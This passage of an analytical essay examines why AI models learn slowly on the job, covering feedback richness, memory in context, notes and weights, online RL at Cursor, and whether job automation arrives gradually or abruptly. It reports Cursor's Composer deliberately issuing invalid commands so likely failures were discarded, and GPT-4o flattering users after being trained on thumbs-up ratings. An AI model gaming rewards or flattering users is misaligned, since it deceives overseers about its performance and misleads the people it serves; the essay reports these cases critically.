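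These modest differences come from the algorithm, since the two methods used the same kind of feedback. They show that the first method for learning from rich feedback did not use all the information in that feedback.

The same paper tests an extreme case in which marks are useless, using 738 mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 512 attempts. Training on these problems with GRPO did not change the models' performance, because every attempt got the same zero. DistIL, which had the correct solutions as feedback, improved most results on other mathematics tests. However, a full solution is far more feedback than most managers provide.

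### A factor of four and a factor of a thousand

Proponents of the algorithm view say humans are at least a thousand times more sample-efficient. Rich feedback mostly reduces the number of attempts a model needs by a factor of one to four. A fourfold saving would shrink a thousandfold gap to 250-fold, and closing it would take about five such savings multiplied together. This counts against the strong form of the feedback view, according to which a model with comments would need only a few times as many attempts as a person.

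The two numbers measure different things. The estimates of the human advantage come from word counts and video games, and nobody gave people the 131 programming problems with the same error messages and counted their attempts. If people needed two or three attempts at each problem, SDPO's 40 attempts would be 13 to 20 times as many. But contest programmers have practised for years, so even that comparison would mix learning speed with prior knowledge.

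The saving also depends on the accuracy at which it is measured. Hübotter and colleagues measured the factor of four at GRPO's final accuracy. GRPO never reached 48.8%, so there is no finite ratio at that level. There is also no finite ratio for the 738 mathematics problems, where the model learned nothing from marks, or for Knights and Knaves at 80%. A single ratio doesn't capture that rich feedback can let a model slowly learn a task it otherwise couldn't learn at all.

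Error messages are also poorer feedback than a good manager gives, because they describe a failure without explaining the purpose of the task, and none of these models could ask what a comment meant. Better comments could therefore save more. But one comment on a memo could in principle replace about 82 marks, so a fourfold saving suggests that current methods may use only part of what a message contains. Combining SDPO with GRPO helped the smallest model but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on the eight-billion-parameter one, so the savings don't simply add up.

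Weak feedback seems to explain some of the slowness, and perhaps most of it in tasks where a model hardly ever succeeds. In ordinary cases, a large part of the slowness remains when the feedback improves. The experiments can't show whether better algorithms, larger models or better comments would remove the rest.

### Four combinations of feedback and algorithm

To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the algorithm, experiments need to test both marks and rich feedback with both the standard algorithm and the new one. Two papers come close to reporting all four combinations.

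| Experiment | Standard algorithm, marks | Standard algorithm, rich feedback | New algorithm, marks | New algorithm, rich feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO on programming | 41.2% | no direct test | 42.6% | 48.3% |
| Critiques on Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | lower than with critiques | 80.2% |

In the programming row, 42.6% is the result when the teacher saw only the model's own successes, which can be identified from marks. Switching from GRPO to the new algorithm therefore added 1.4 points when both used only marks, and giving the new algorithm rich feedback added another 5.7. The new algorithm's figures come from 60 training steps and GRPO's from 80, so small differences mean little.

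Hübotter and colleagues ran an experiment that partly substitutes for the missing combination. They averaged SDPO's credits over each attempt, so that every token in the attempt got the same number, as in GRPO. This version still did clearly better than GRPO, which shows that rich feedback can help even when the update uses only one number per attempt. However, that number came from the self-teacher, so the comparison also changed the algorithm. Giving each token its own credit improved results further.

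Song and colleagues came closest to the full comparison. They trained with two algorithms, two-turn GRPO and their own method of learning from second answers. With each, they either gave the model a critique or told it only whether its answer was correct. Critiques generally worked better with both algorithms, but under GRPO they made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves. The model had used the critique to improve its second answer but had no effective way to apply what it learned to its first.

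Neither change did much there without the other, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the gain belongs to each. Anyone making the changes one at a time would have credited whichever came second, because better feedback alone produced no improvement and the new algorithm alone produced only a small part of it.

On Binary Matrix, however, richer feedback may have helped a standard algorithm. Two-turn GRPO reached 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO, without any special step for learning from second answers. The untrained model solved only one puzzle in a thousand, so the critiques may simply have given it some early successes that GRPO could reinforce. But the researchers didn't report a version of this test with "correct" or "incorrect" in place of the critique, so a second try alone may explain the gain.

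A cleaner test would pair each kind of feedback with each algorithm, as Song and colleagues did, and take the comments and the marks from one judge, as Luo and colleagues did. It would count the attempts needed to reach several levels of accuracy, on both training problems and new ones, and have people learn the same tasks from the same comments. The judge should also know no more than the learner. Otherwise the model could improve because the comments contained the judge's extra knowledge, and the test would again fail to separate the effect of better feedback from that of more prior knowledge.

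## What deployed systems learn from use, and why corrections do not last

In the memo example, today's models can usually apply the manager's note as soon as they read it. The remaining problem is making the correction last. A system can store a correction in its context, in written notes or in its weights.

### Context, notes and weights

The manager could keep one conversation open for months so that her note stayed in the model's context, but this would take a lot of memory. A model stores numbers for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to process the text again. In Llama 3 70B, these take up 320 kilobytes per token, the figure Patel uses in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. An employee who takes in 2,000 words an hour gets through about two million words, or roughly 2.6 million tokens, in six months of work. Keeping them all in context would take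 more than 800 gigabytes, about six times as much as the model's weights.

Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel doubts that memory is the main obstacle. But models tend to perform worse with very long contexts. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told him that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than its users later give it. Video also fills the context much faster than text does. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a model that watched a colleague's screen would use as many tokens in under three hours as it would for six months' worth of text.

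Patel's other figure, 0.075 bits per training token for the weights, also measures storage, which is a poor guide to learning. Llama 3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so a token can carry at most 17 bits of new information, yet its entry in the working state takes up 2.6 million bits. The model could recalculate almost all of that from the text, and the entry for "the" is as large as the entry for the client's figure. The weights store so little per token on average partly because most training text repeats information in other text, so a model can learn a fact well while storing almost nothing from any one sentence about it. Patel thinks this compression helps a learner to generalise, and a memo writer needs the rule more than a transcript of every memo.

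A written note takes up almost no space and remains after the session ends. Stanford AI Lab sees text as a promising store for continual learning because a system can use new feedback immediately without risking damage to old skills. A manager can also read the notes and delete a wrong one. However, the system has to find the right note and then act on it, and the agents in *TellOnce* often ignored rules that were in their context. Notes also suit rules better than skills. It is easy to write down "lead with the number", but hard to write down how to tell which of three numbers a client cares about.

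A change to the weights takes up no context and could make leading with the number a habit. But the same weights support the model's other skills, which the change could damage. A common compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. One such adapter takes about as much storage as a short phone video, according to the publication Transformer, so a company could store one for every customer. However, adapters work poorly for large changes in skill. Updates also make earlier checks less reliable. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after release.

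Some designs fall between keeping new information in the context and training it into the main model's weights. Google's Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the text contains something surprising, while the main model stays fixed. A later Google design, Nested Learning, has some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

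### One lesson from 400 million requests a day

A few companies do update a model's weights from everyday use. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for suggesting nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its expected reward is

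0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect the data for the next update. It needs fresh data each time because the update formula holds only for suggestions from the current version. At that pace, each update can draw on roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

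The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). So the model seems to have learned mainly when to suggest nothing. That makes the editor less distracting, but it is a single lesson, the same for all users, and it came from a signal that arrives within seconds.

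Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and can produce a new version every five hours. In tests comparing versions on real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest for so much data. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress.

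Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

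Jackson and colleagues are still exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Patel thinks companies train the same lessons into a model for all users because a single user's sessions contain too little data for current weight updates. Cursor's method could teach a model that people generally like short memos, but one manager's wish to see the number first would barely affect the average.

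### When approval teaches the wrong lesson

More data doesn't help if the signal measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI withdrew the update completely, The Decoder (2025) reported.

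A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. People often like praise, and someone who gets bad advice may not find out for weeks. Collecting more ratings measures momentary approval more precisely, but that approval is still the wrong target. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings in small trials before a release, so its trials of this model were unlikely to reveal the problem.

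OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But better algorithms can't fix ratings that reward flattery, because a more sample-efficient model would learn from them to flatter people sooner.

### How many corrections it takes

Written corrections contain more information than ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) adapts SDPO, the self-distillation method, to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no and complains when the model answers "YES, water is wet." Training then makes the extra words less likely. An unrelated next message, such as a multiplication question, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

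Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 50,000 such exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The gains are small, perhaps because the users wanted different things and were reacting to answers from older models.

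Learning one user's preferences took far fewer interactions. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who wanted them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

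This is encouraging evidence that weights can hold one person's corrections, but other models simulated the users and judged the results, and style is one of the easier things to change. On the summaries, an untrained model did about as well through in-context learning from one short description of the user, while the weight updates needed 50 to 200 interactions.

Evidence of retention over longer periods is harder to find. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations of small models at work, some lasting a year. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most runs used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a simulated online shop. When the judge knew which attempts had really succeeded, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week. In the one such run that lasted a year, the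 score stayed near that level.

A few accepted attempts were sometimes enough for the model to learn. Eight runs learned from only one to seven accepted attempts in two weeks, and seven of those runs reached scores between 34 and 61. That is close to the number of corrections a person needs, but the model had mostly learned a very simple skill, which was to finish the purchase. Before training, it bought something on only 19% of the tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on real successes, it bought something on 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before.

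Training on a few failed attempts could undo the model's progress. In 20 runs, a second small model decided which attempts to accept based on the shoppers' reactions, and it sometimes misclassified thanks for trying as approval. Seven of these runs included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of the seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. When the model judged its own attempts instead, its average score reached 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. In five runs that each lasted a year, it could also read the shoppers' comments, and the final average was 5. This fits Greenblatt's suspicion that models judge their own work poorly.

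Kongsilp then had the second model first check whether a reaction was a clear verdict. This cut the share of polite give-ups and complaints that it misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five runs with this version scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, but had lost most of their gains after 60 days, when they scored 9 to 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had succeeded. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the real results. Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded, and suggests testing whether too few lessons were the cause by limiting the judge that knows the real results to two lessons a day. Larger models might behave differently.

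### Losing skills that nobody practises

Kongsilp also had a 1.7-billion-parameter model serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop for 30 days. The tests included customers of a phone company, whose problems the model never practised. These are the average shares of test tasks it completed before and after training:

| Tasks | Learned from real successes | Learned from customers' reactions |
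|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Shop | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Phone company (not practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

Customers' reactions determined which conversations the model learned from, and only 20% of those conversations had succeeded. The customers couldn't see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent for cancelling flights it hadn't cancelled. Reading their messages more carefully would not have helped, because the customers didn't know the flights were still booked. A client who thanks the analyst for a memo that misstates the saving gives the same misleading signal.

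Learning only from real successes also hurt performance. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, and its score on phone-company tasks fell by two-thirds. With three runs and small tests, changes of less than ten percentage points may be noise, but the phone-company score fell in every run of this kind, including three with the smaller model.

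How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training procedure. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to copy the assistant's answers in the real conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9% and its score on a knowledge test fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, probably in part because some of those answers came from weaker models. Training on the same conversations with SDPO instead raised the AlpacaEval score to 46.1% and left the knowledge score almost unchanged.

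### Distilling a session into the weights

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested whether self-distillation could add new skills without losing old ones. This time the teacher receives an expert's example instead of feedback. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy the expert's words, which pulls it further from its original behaviour. The fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original was 1.26, compared with 0.68 for the teacher.

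The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions, software tools and medical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined rapidly once training moved on to the next, but with self-distillation the model kept earlier skills while it learned new ones. Self-distillation also worked better for teaching new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters that had happened since its original training, the self-distilled model answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on those facts only indirectly, the self-distilled model scored 98% and the fine-tuned one 80%. A model given the right article in its context scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones, so on this test, training facts into the weights worked nearly as well as supplying them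 in context.

The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the model still lost some earlier abilities. As with SDPO, larger models gain more. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but it did four points better with a seven-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. That trend is promising for the much larger models in commercial use. But every training question came with an expert's example, which is far more help than one note from a manager.

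Patel proposes using an entire working session as the teacher's context. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs-up, after which training would distil what it had learned into the base model. This would avoid the need for a program to check the work. One problem is that once the student makes a mistake, the teacher's guidance on the rest of the attempt is much less useful. Patel thinks the teacher could fix this by rewriting the attempt from the mistake onwards.

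The thumbs-up seems to me the weaker part of the plan, given how easily people approve failed work.

A user may be happy with a week's work long before anyone finds its mistakes, and the model would then learn the mistakes too.

### Replaying old attempts and rehearsing new ones

Another remedy is to learn more from each attempt. Most current methods use an attempt for a few weight updates and then discard it, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Replay means storing attempts and training on them again. But the model changes quickly, so a stored attempt soon reflects the choices of an outdated version, and training on it can become unstable. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) discard attempts above a certain age, mix the rest with fresh ones, and favour attempts whose rewards differed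 most from those of their group. Their method beat standard GRPO on mathematics at three model sizes. *ReFlow* (2026) still treats as an open question whether replay can save effort without making training less likely to settle on a good model.

Developers can also protect old skills through replay, which mixes earlier material into new training. Outsiders rarely have a model's original training data, so *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests similar web text as a substitute. Adding one old example for every new one doubles the computation. Replay also preserves bad lessons. In one of Kongsilp's runs, the system learned on the first night from a single failure for which it had been thanked, then scored zero for the next 60 days while it kept replaying its bad lessons.

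Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation of a particular user's work, practise in it and update its weights. EfficientZero V2 practised Atari games in much this way. Cursor's experience suggests that the user would be the hardest part of office work to simulate. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate the computer that runs Composer's commands than the person directing Composer, which is one reason they train on real users.

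For the memo, a model could easily simulate the figures and file formats, but it would have to guess how the manager would respond. If it simulated a manager who always wanted a number at the top, it would learn to put one there even when the client had asked for a recommendation. Rehearsal could turn one note into a firm habit whether or not the model had read the note correctly.

### Work that happens only once

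All these methods need experience, and many kinds of work provide very little. Patel argues that models improve fastest where developers can restart a task thousands of times from the same point. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same purchase. He thinks this helps explain why models have been slow to learn to operate websites, even though a program can easily check whether the right item arrived. Developers can build copies of websites for models to practise on, but they can't copy a court case, an election campaign or a new business, where the result may also take years to arrive.

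Slow progress on websites is only suggestive evidence because, as Patel acknowledges, models also see less good visual material in pretraining and video fills their context quickly. But repetition matters for a more general reason. When several attempts start from the same point, their results can differ only because of chance or what the model did, and enough attempts average out the chance. GRPO relies on this by comparing each attempt with the others in its group, so an attempt in a group of one gets zero credit whatever its result. A client receives each memo only once, so GRPO could learn nothing from the reply.

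Other algorithms can manage without exact repeats. Cursor can't test two suggestions on the same programmer at the same moment, but it can average over millions of similar moments and sees the results almost at once. Work that happens only once is therefore hardest to learn when similar cases are rare or results are slow. Pooling experience from many copies of a model would help with what clients have in common, but much less with what one manager wants.

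According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training a model on enough repeatable tasks can make it good at learning unfamiliar ones within a session, without thousands of attempts. Patel considers it an open question whether this will work. Even if it does, the model would lose what it learned when the session ended unless the system could store the lessons in notes or weights.

### Too little feedback and too little learning from it

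Patel concludes that work of this kind demands sample efficiency. One could equally say that it provides too little feedback, and a rough formula shows that both are true:

attempts needed = K / (b × e)

Here K is the number of bits the learner still needs, b is the number of bits each attempt provides, and e is the share of those bits that the learner turns into lasting change. The formula is a simplification, since it treats each repetition of the same note as a fresh chance to retain part of it. In the earlier example, a manager's note was worth 6.6 bits, as much as 82 pass/fail marks when 1% of attempts pass. To learn that much, a learner would need this many memos:

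| Feedback on each memo | Retains everything | Retains a tenth | Retains a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail mark | 82 | 820 | 8,200 |
| Manager's note | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose the manager asks for 20 memos a year. With only marks, even a perfect learner would need four years, and only better feedback or more prior knowledge could shorten that. With notes, a learner that retains a tenth of each would succeed within six months, but one that retains a hundredth would need five years. The slower learner is limited by its algorithm, since the same feedback is good enough for the faster one.

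The summary-writing experiment allows a very rough estimate of how much a model retains from feedback through weight updates. The model needed 50 to 200 interactions to match the results of putting a short description in context. If each of the simulated user's replies had contained as much information as that description, the model would have retained 0.5% to 2% of the information in each reply. The replies probably contained less, so the true share is probably higher. If the model retained 2%, the manager would have to write her note on 50 memos, which would take two and a half years.

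## Which answer implies gradual arrival and which implies abrupt arrival

If weak feedback is the limit, the share of jobs that AI can learn by doing seems likely to grow gradually, because companies would have to collect better feedback for each occupation separately. If the limit is a missing learning algorithm, the share seems likely to jump once the algorithm is discovered, because it would help with every job at once.

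Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example of work that requires feedback specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist said that part of her job was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this, since image classification is a textbook problem. Patel thinks this reply missed the difficulty, which is that a model would need one training programme for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for the laboratory's next small task, and building them all wouldn't be worth the effort. If AI has to learn work in this way, progress will be slow even within one occupation.

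He uses robotics as an example of what a single algorithm could do. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate a robot by remote control within hours, so existing hardware can already do useful work. Developers collect data in a thousand different homes on how to pick up dishes and fold laundry because they lack an algorithm that learns as quickly as a person. A better algorithm would make much of that collection unnecessary for every task the robot can physically do.

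Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that learning algorithms carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can learn either game. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. These examples are famous successes, so they may exaggerate how often an algorithm carries over. But they make it plausible that one discovery could help both a bookkeeper and a biologist.

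The link between weak feedback and gradual arrival is weaker, because companies could collect feedback in every occupation at the same time. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce 300 years of experience in four months. With a million volunteers, a thousand occupations could do this in parallel. Recordings of people at work don't correct a model's own mistakes, and the calculation assumes a far more sample-efficient learner than today's. Even so, collecting the data would take decades only if companies lacked the money or permission to do it faster.

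### A model of how many jobs AI could learn

A simple model with invented numbers helps to show what decides between the two forecasts. Suppose that different jobs supply between 10 and 1,000,000 usable corrections in six months, and that they are spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale. As many jobs then supply 10 to 100 corrections as supply 100,000 to 1,000,000. A learner that needs N corrections can learn any job that supplies at least N, so the share of jobs it can learn in six months is

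(6 − log₁₀ N) / 5

A learner that needs 100,000 corrections can learn 20% of jobs. Halving that number adds 6 percentage points, and cutting it a hundredfold adds 40. The fourfold reduction that Hübotter and colleagues measured on programming problems would add 12 points if it applied to every job.

A learner may need fewer corrections because each one contains more information or because the learner retains more of each. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the two improvements affect different numbers of jobs.

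Suppose accountants hold 1% of jobs, and their firms start to annotate every mistake their AI systems make. The share of jobs that AI can learn would rise by at most one percentage point. Now suppose developers find a general way to make models ask good questions about vague comments. Managers in every occupation would then give more useful feedback without any special effort. If this halved the number of corrections needed everywhere, the share would rise by 6 points, even though the improvement was in the feedback.

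An improvement in the algorithm can also help only some jobs. A better version of GRPO would help programmers, because a computer can restart their tasks many times, but it would do little for lawyers, who can argue each case only once.

The forecast therefore depends on how general an improvement is, how large it is, and how quickly it comes. A hundredfold cut that came as one halving a year would take almost seven years, and the share of jobs would grow by only 6 points a year. If one discovery produced the same cut, the share could grow by all 40 points within months.

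### When many jobs need the same thing

Nobody has counted how many usable corrections each job supplies, and an even spread is only the simplest assumption. For example, 60% of jobs might supply between 1,000 and 2,000 corrections in six months, with the other 40% spread evenly over the whole range.

| Corrections the learner needs | Share of jobs if evenly spread | Share of jobs if 60% are clustered |
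|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 54% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 84% |
| 100 | 80% | 92% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Most halvings now add only about 2 points, but the one from 2,000 to 1,000 adds 62. Arrival could therefore be abrupt without an abrupt discovery, because steady progress in either feedback or algorithms would seem to achieve little for years and then open up most jobs at once.

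Where jobs cluster also affects when the jump comes. An analyst who writes 20 memos a year and gets one note on each receives ten corrections in six months, which is at the very bottom of the range. If most office jobs are like hers, the jump will come only when models learn from about as few corrections as people do.

There is some evidence against sudden jumps so far. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crashing waves", which are abrupt jumps across narrow sets of tasks, from "rising tides", which are broad and continuous improvements. They had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and found little evidence of crashing waves. According to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view*, the contrary view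 came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which had found that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a few years. Even that would be gradual by the definition used here, since an abrupt arrival takes months.

The study measures how well models perform tasks, but the forecast is about whether they can learn a job by doing it. Models could improve smoothly at thousands of tasks and still be as bad as before at retaining corrections.

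A smooth rise in task performance can also produce a sharper rise in the number of jobs AI can do. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and a system has to do all of them acceptably. If it has an independent 90% chance of success on each task, it completes the whole job 35% of the time. Raising that chance to 99% increases the completion rate to 90%.

### Why the last missing part looks decisive

Learning on the job may also require several parts that achieve little separately. A system that loses every lesson overnight will never learn a job, however well it interprets notes and however many corrections the job supplies. Its developers could spend years improving interpretation, enough to cut the number of corrections a system with good retention would need from 100,000 to 1,000. In the evenly spread version of the model, the share of jobs their own system could learn would stay at zero throughout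 those years, then jump to 60% if they solved retention.

If the developers had solved retention at the start, the share would have gone from zero to 20% and then risen to 60% over several years as interpretation improved. The final systems would be identical. People who lived through the first history would say retention had been the limit all along, and would probably call its solution a breakthrough. If the developers had instead perfected retention while interpretation was missing, people would have said the same about interpretation.

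The longer the last missing part takes to arrive, the more the others can improve in the meantime and the larger the final jump becomes. Either feedback or the algorithm could be that last part. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, written critiques improved a model's first answers only with an algorithm designed to learn from them. A company that had already collected excellent comments from thousands of workplaces could see a sudden improvement from a fairly small change in its algorithm, as could a company with an excellent algorithm that gained access to such comments.

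Developers rarely lack a part completely. Written notes already retain some corrections, and small adapters retain a few more. If a part is weak but present, improvements to it multiply with improvements to the others, so their order doesn't matter. A tenfold improvement in retention would add 20 points regardless of when it came. Whether the last part produces a jump depends on how well its poor substitutes worked before it arrived.

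### The comparison with in-context learning

Patel expects gradual arrival, even though he thinks the learning algorithm is the limit, which implies abrupt arrival under the simple mapping. He doubts that anyone will find the whole solution at once. He compares continual learning with in-context learning, which became famous in 2020 when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Models have since become better at understanding their context and can take in much more of it, and Patel sees plenty of room for improvement in both.

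In December 2025 he predicted that within a year companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. By 2030 he expected significant progress and hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but not the automation of all office work.

Six months earlier, in his 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he had given a commercial reason for this. AI companies have a strong incentive to release innovations quickly, so customers should see a "broken early version" long before a system that learns as people do. He also observed that ideas that look simple in hindsight can take a long time to get working. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is easy to describe, but o1, the OpenAI model that made it famous, came about two years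 after GPT-4.

The comparison is good evidence about how research usually proceeds but weaker evidence about how employers will respond, because mistakes in lasting learning do more damage. When a model misreads an example in its context, the error ends with the session, but if it retains the wrong lesson from a manager's note, it may repeat the error for months. Further bad lessons can also build on the first, as happened in Kongsilp's simulated shop. Employers might therefore reject several early versions that learn fairly well, and then many might adopt a slightly better one whose mistakes are tolerable.

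Early versions may also help developers improve later ones. Each release would show them which lessons a system retains and which it gets wrong in real workplaces, information that is hard to get from laboratory tests. This could speed up progress while keeping it continuous.

### Copying between companies

Patel also expects rival companies to soon copy any early success and improve it a little, because users will be able to work out roughly how the new feature was implemented. He points out that earlier advantages that were supposed to be self-reinforcing, such as data from chatbot users, did not give any company a lasting lead. He suspects that rumours, reverse engineering and the hiring of rivals' staff are among the reasons.

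This is a good argument that no one company will dominate the market, but it is less useful for predicting how quickly AI will learn jobs. If one company found a general algorithm in March and its rivals had all copied it by July, every company's customers would benefit within months. Competition would make the arrival more abrupt for the economy as a whole, even though no single company gained much from it.

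Copying also supports gradual arrival, because a company that expects its rivals to catch up soon has little reason to wait until its system is complete. It will release each improvement while it still has a lead, so customers will get many small improvements instead of one large one.

### Paying for better learning with computing

A system might learn from very few corrections and still be too expensive to use in most jobs. Greenblatt raised this possibility in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, where Patel had suggested that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. Greenblatt replied that this might not happen so quickly if sample-efficient learning takes a lot of computing.

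He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes, in a single training run. If an AI learned as much as the best human learners from each experience, with no more computing than a brain uses, companies could therefore produce vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. An AI that learns less well than this must learn less from each experience, need more computing to learn as much, or both.

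The known methods suggest that greater sample efficiency usually requires more computing. EfficientZero V2 simulates at least 4,000 steps of an Atari game for every step it plays. The online essay on the sample-efficiency gap predicts that this pattern will continue, because developers will run out of improvements that save both data and computing, and will then have to use more computing for practice and planning to make further gains. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also expects that a model that practiced a user's work in simulation would use huge amounts of computing.

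Even if a sample-efficient algorithm were discovered abruptly, a high price could make learning on the job arrive gradually. Suppose employers would pay between $100 and $1,000,000 to have a system learn a job, depending on the job, and that jobs are again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If learning a job costs $100,000, it is worthwhile for 25% of jobs, and each halving of the cost adds about 7.5 percentage points. The algorithm might work for every job on the day of its discovery, but most employers would wait for it to become cheaper.

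Chip supply is another constraint. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing to run models for users. If learning from an hour of work took ten times as much computing as the work itself, each learning agent would use 11 times as much as an ordinary one, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could run only one-eleventh as many. It would have to reserve learning agents for the most valuable work until it could build more data centres.

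This constraint matters much less for lessons that many workplaces can share. Greenblatt expects developers to rely on learning something once and deploying it many times, which spreads the cost over every copy. A lesson in reconciling accounts might cost $1 million, but that is only $1 per user across a million users.

### Copies that share what they learn

AI systems could have an advantage over people because copies of one model can combine what they learn. A person who spends ten years as a tax lawyer can't transfer that experience to a colleague. Patel imagines copies of an AI doing different jobs throughout the economy and merging their lessons, so that one system is in effect learning every job at once. He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with a more specific version, in which specialised agents work and a central model periodically distils what they learned.

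AI learning on the job could arrive abruptly without any improvement in sample efficiency if enough copies pool their experience. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo imagined a collective of AI agents that needs 1,000 times as much data as a person to become good at something, but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 10,000 copies, each gathering as much useful experience per day as a person does, the collective would learn ten times as fast as a person. It would take about 18 days to learn a job that takes a person six months.

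Kokotajlo makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. The same problem applies to ordinary work. In the evenly spread model, pooling the experience of 1,000 copies in one occupation multiplies the supply of corrections by 1,000 and adds as many as 60 points, but only if the corrections all teach the same things. A copy at one firm can't learn what "goes to legal" means at another.

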